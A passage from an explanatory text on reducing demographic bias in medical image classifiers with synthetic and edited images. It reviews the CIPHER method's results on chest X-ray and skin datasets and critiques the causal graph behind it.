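Balancing by discarding examples wastes data, and reweighting makes a model depend heavily on a few rare cases. Image generators can supply the missing examples instead. If a generator has learned perfectly what images look like for each combination of label and group, it samples from $P(X \mid Y, A)$. Adding its images until the groups' label rates match is then equivalent to balancing, with the results shown in the table of invented examples. This would remove the prevalence disparity but reproduce the difference in presentation and the effects of wrong labels.

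Editing real images can do more, and perfect editing would remove the shortcut without an adversary. Suppose software could change only the sensitive features $X_A$, and developers used it to add a copy of every image with the other group's appearance and the same label. Each image would then occur once with each appearance, so the apparent group would no longer help predict the label under any of the three mechanisms. A model trained on these images would make the same estimates as one without access to the group, so it would still make the errors that come from averaging the groups' rules.

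In practice, a generator may change more than its users intend. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares three ways of controlling a generator that adds chest X-rays to counteract an association between sex and pleural effusion. For models trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC, the difference in AUROC between the sexes was slightly smaller with all three. The difference between age groups, which the researchers had not tried to control, depended significantly on the method.

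*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that generated images can introduce their own biases. To check whether the images helped, developers need labelled test data that represent the patients on whom the model will be used, which may be the data they lack.

### CIPHER and its four pathways

Jia and colleagues designed CIPHER to counteract several sources of bias at once. It uses Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into an image step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. They trained it further on medical images with prompts that included information such as age, sex and race. CIPHER combines four kinds of artificial image:

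- new images generated from a disease alone;
- new images generated from a disease and a chosen group;
- real images edited to change the group but keep the disease;
- real images edited to change the disease but keep the group.

To edit a real image, the program first computes how to reproduce it from noise, then repeats the process with a changed prompt. This is meant to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy.

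The researchers trained diagnostic networks on equal numbers of real and artificial images. The chest X-ray experiments used 14,138 training images from CheXpert Plus, an extended version of CheXpert, and 8,347 test images from MIMIC to check performance at another hospital. The skin experiments used MILK10K, a collection of 10,480 images. The table shows how much CIPHER reduced the gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups, compared with images generated from the disease alone.

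| Test data | Attribute | Reduction in the gap | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus | age | 0.019 | 21.8% |
| CheXpert Plus | race | 0.013 | 32.5% |
| MIMIC | age | 0.038 | 35.8% |
| MIMIC | race | 0.028 | 43.7% |
| MILK10K | age | 0.010 | 8.5% |
| MILK10K | sex | 0.023 | 46.6% |
| MILK10K | skin tone | 0.074 | 61.6% |

Average AUROC also rose slightly, by 0.003 on CheXpert Plus, 0.001 on MIMIC and 0.027 on MILK10K, so the smaller gaps did not come from making the model worse overall. The MIMIC results are the most persuasive, since neither the generator nor the classifiers had been trained on that hospital's images. The skin results are weaker evidence because Jia and colleagues trained the generator on all 10,480 images, which probably included the test images. Comparing the best and worst of several groups also makes the gap sensitive to chance, especially with seven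 age bands.

The percentages measure improvement over another kind of artificial data, and we cannot tell from them which bias CIPHER corrected. Jia and colleagues argue that CIPHER blocks every route by which the group can bias the images. Their causal graph has four such routes, but their names for these routes do not always match what d-separation implies.

| Route in the graph | Their name | What the arrows imply |
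|---|---|---|
| group → image | population bias | sensitive features, or a presentation disparity if the group alters signs of disease |
| group → disease → image | manifestation bias | a prevalence disparity |
| group → sampling → image | prevalence bias | no shortcut if only the group affects sampling |
| group → disease → sampling → image | environment bias | a prevalence disparity followed by selection on the disease |

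Jia and colleagues describe manifestation bias as a difference in how the same disease looks in different groups. But along the path they draw, the group cannot influence the image once the disease is held fixed. For the same disease to look different across groups, there must also be a direct arrow from group to image, which they list separately as population bias.

The sampling routes have a similar problem, because an arrow from sampling to image means that including a patient in the dataset changes the patient's scan. Selection normally creates a shortcut through the collider in group → sampling ← disease. The written description of environment bias mentions that group and disease jointly affect who is included, but the collider path is not among the four, which all follow the arrows from group to image.

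The graph also cannot represent annotation disparities, because its single variable for the disease label does not separate the disease from what doctors recorded. If doctors missed half of the illnesses in group 1, the generator would learn that some images with clear signs of disease show healthy members of that group. Editing the patient's apparent group in such an image would carry the wrong label over to the new image. The tests on CheXpert Plus and MIMIC could easily fail to reveal the problem, because they also measure performance against recorded diagnoses.
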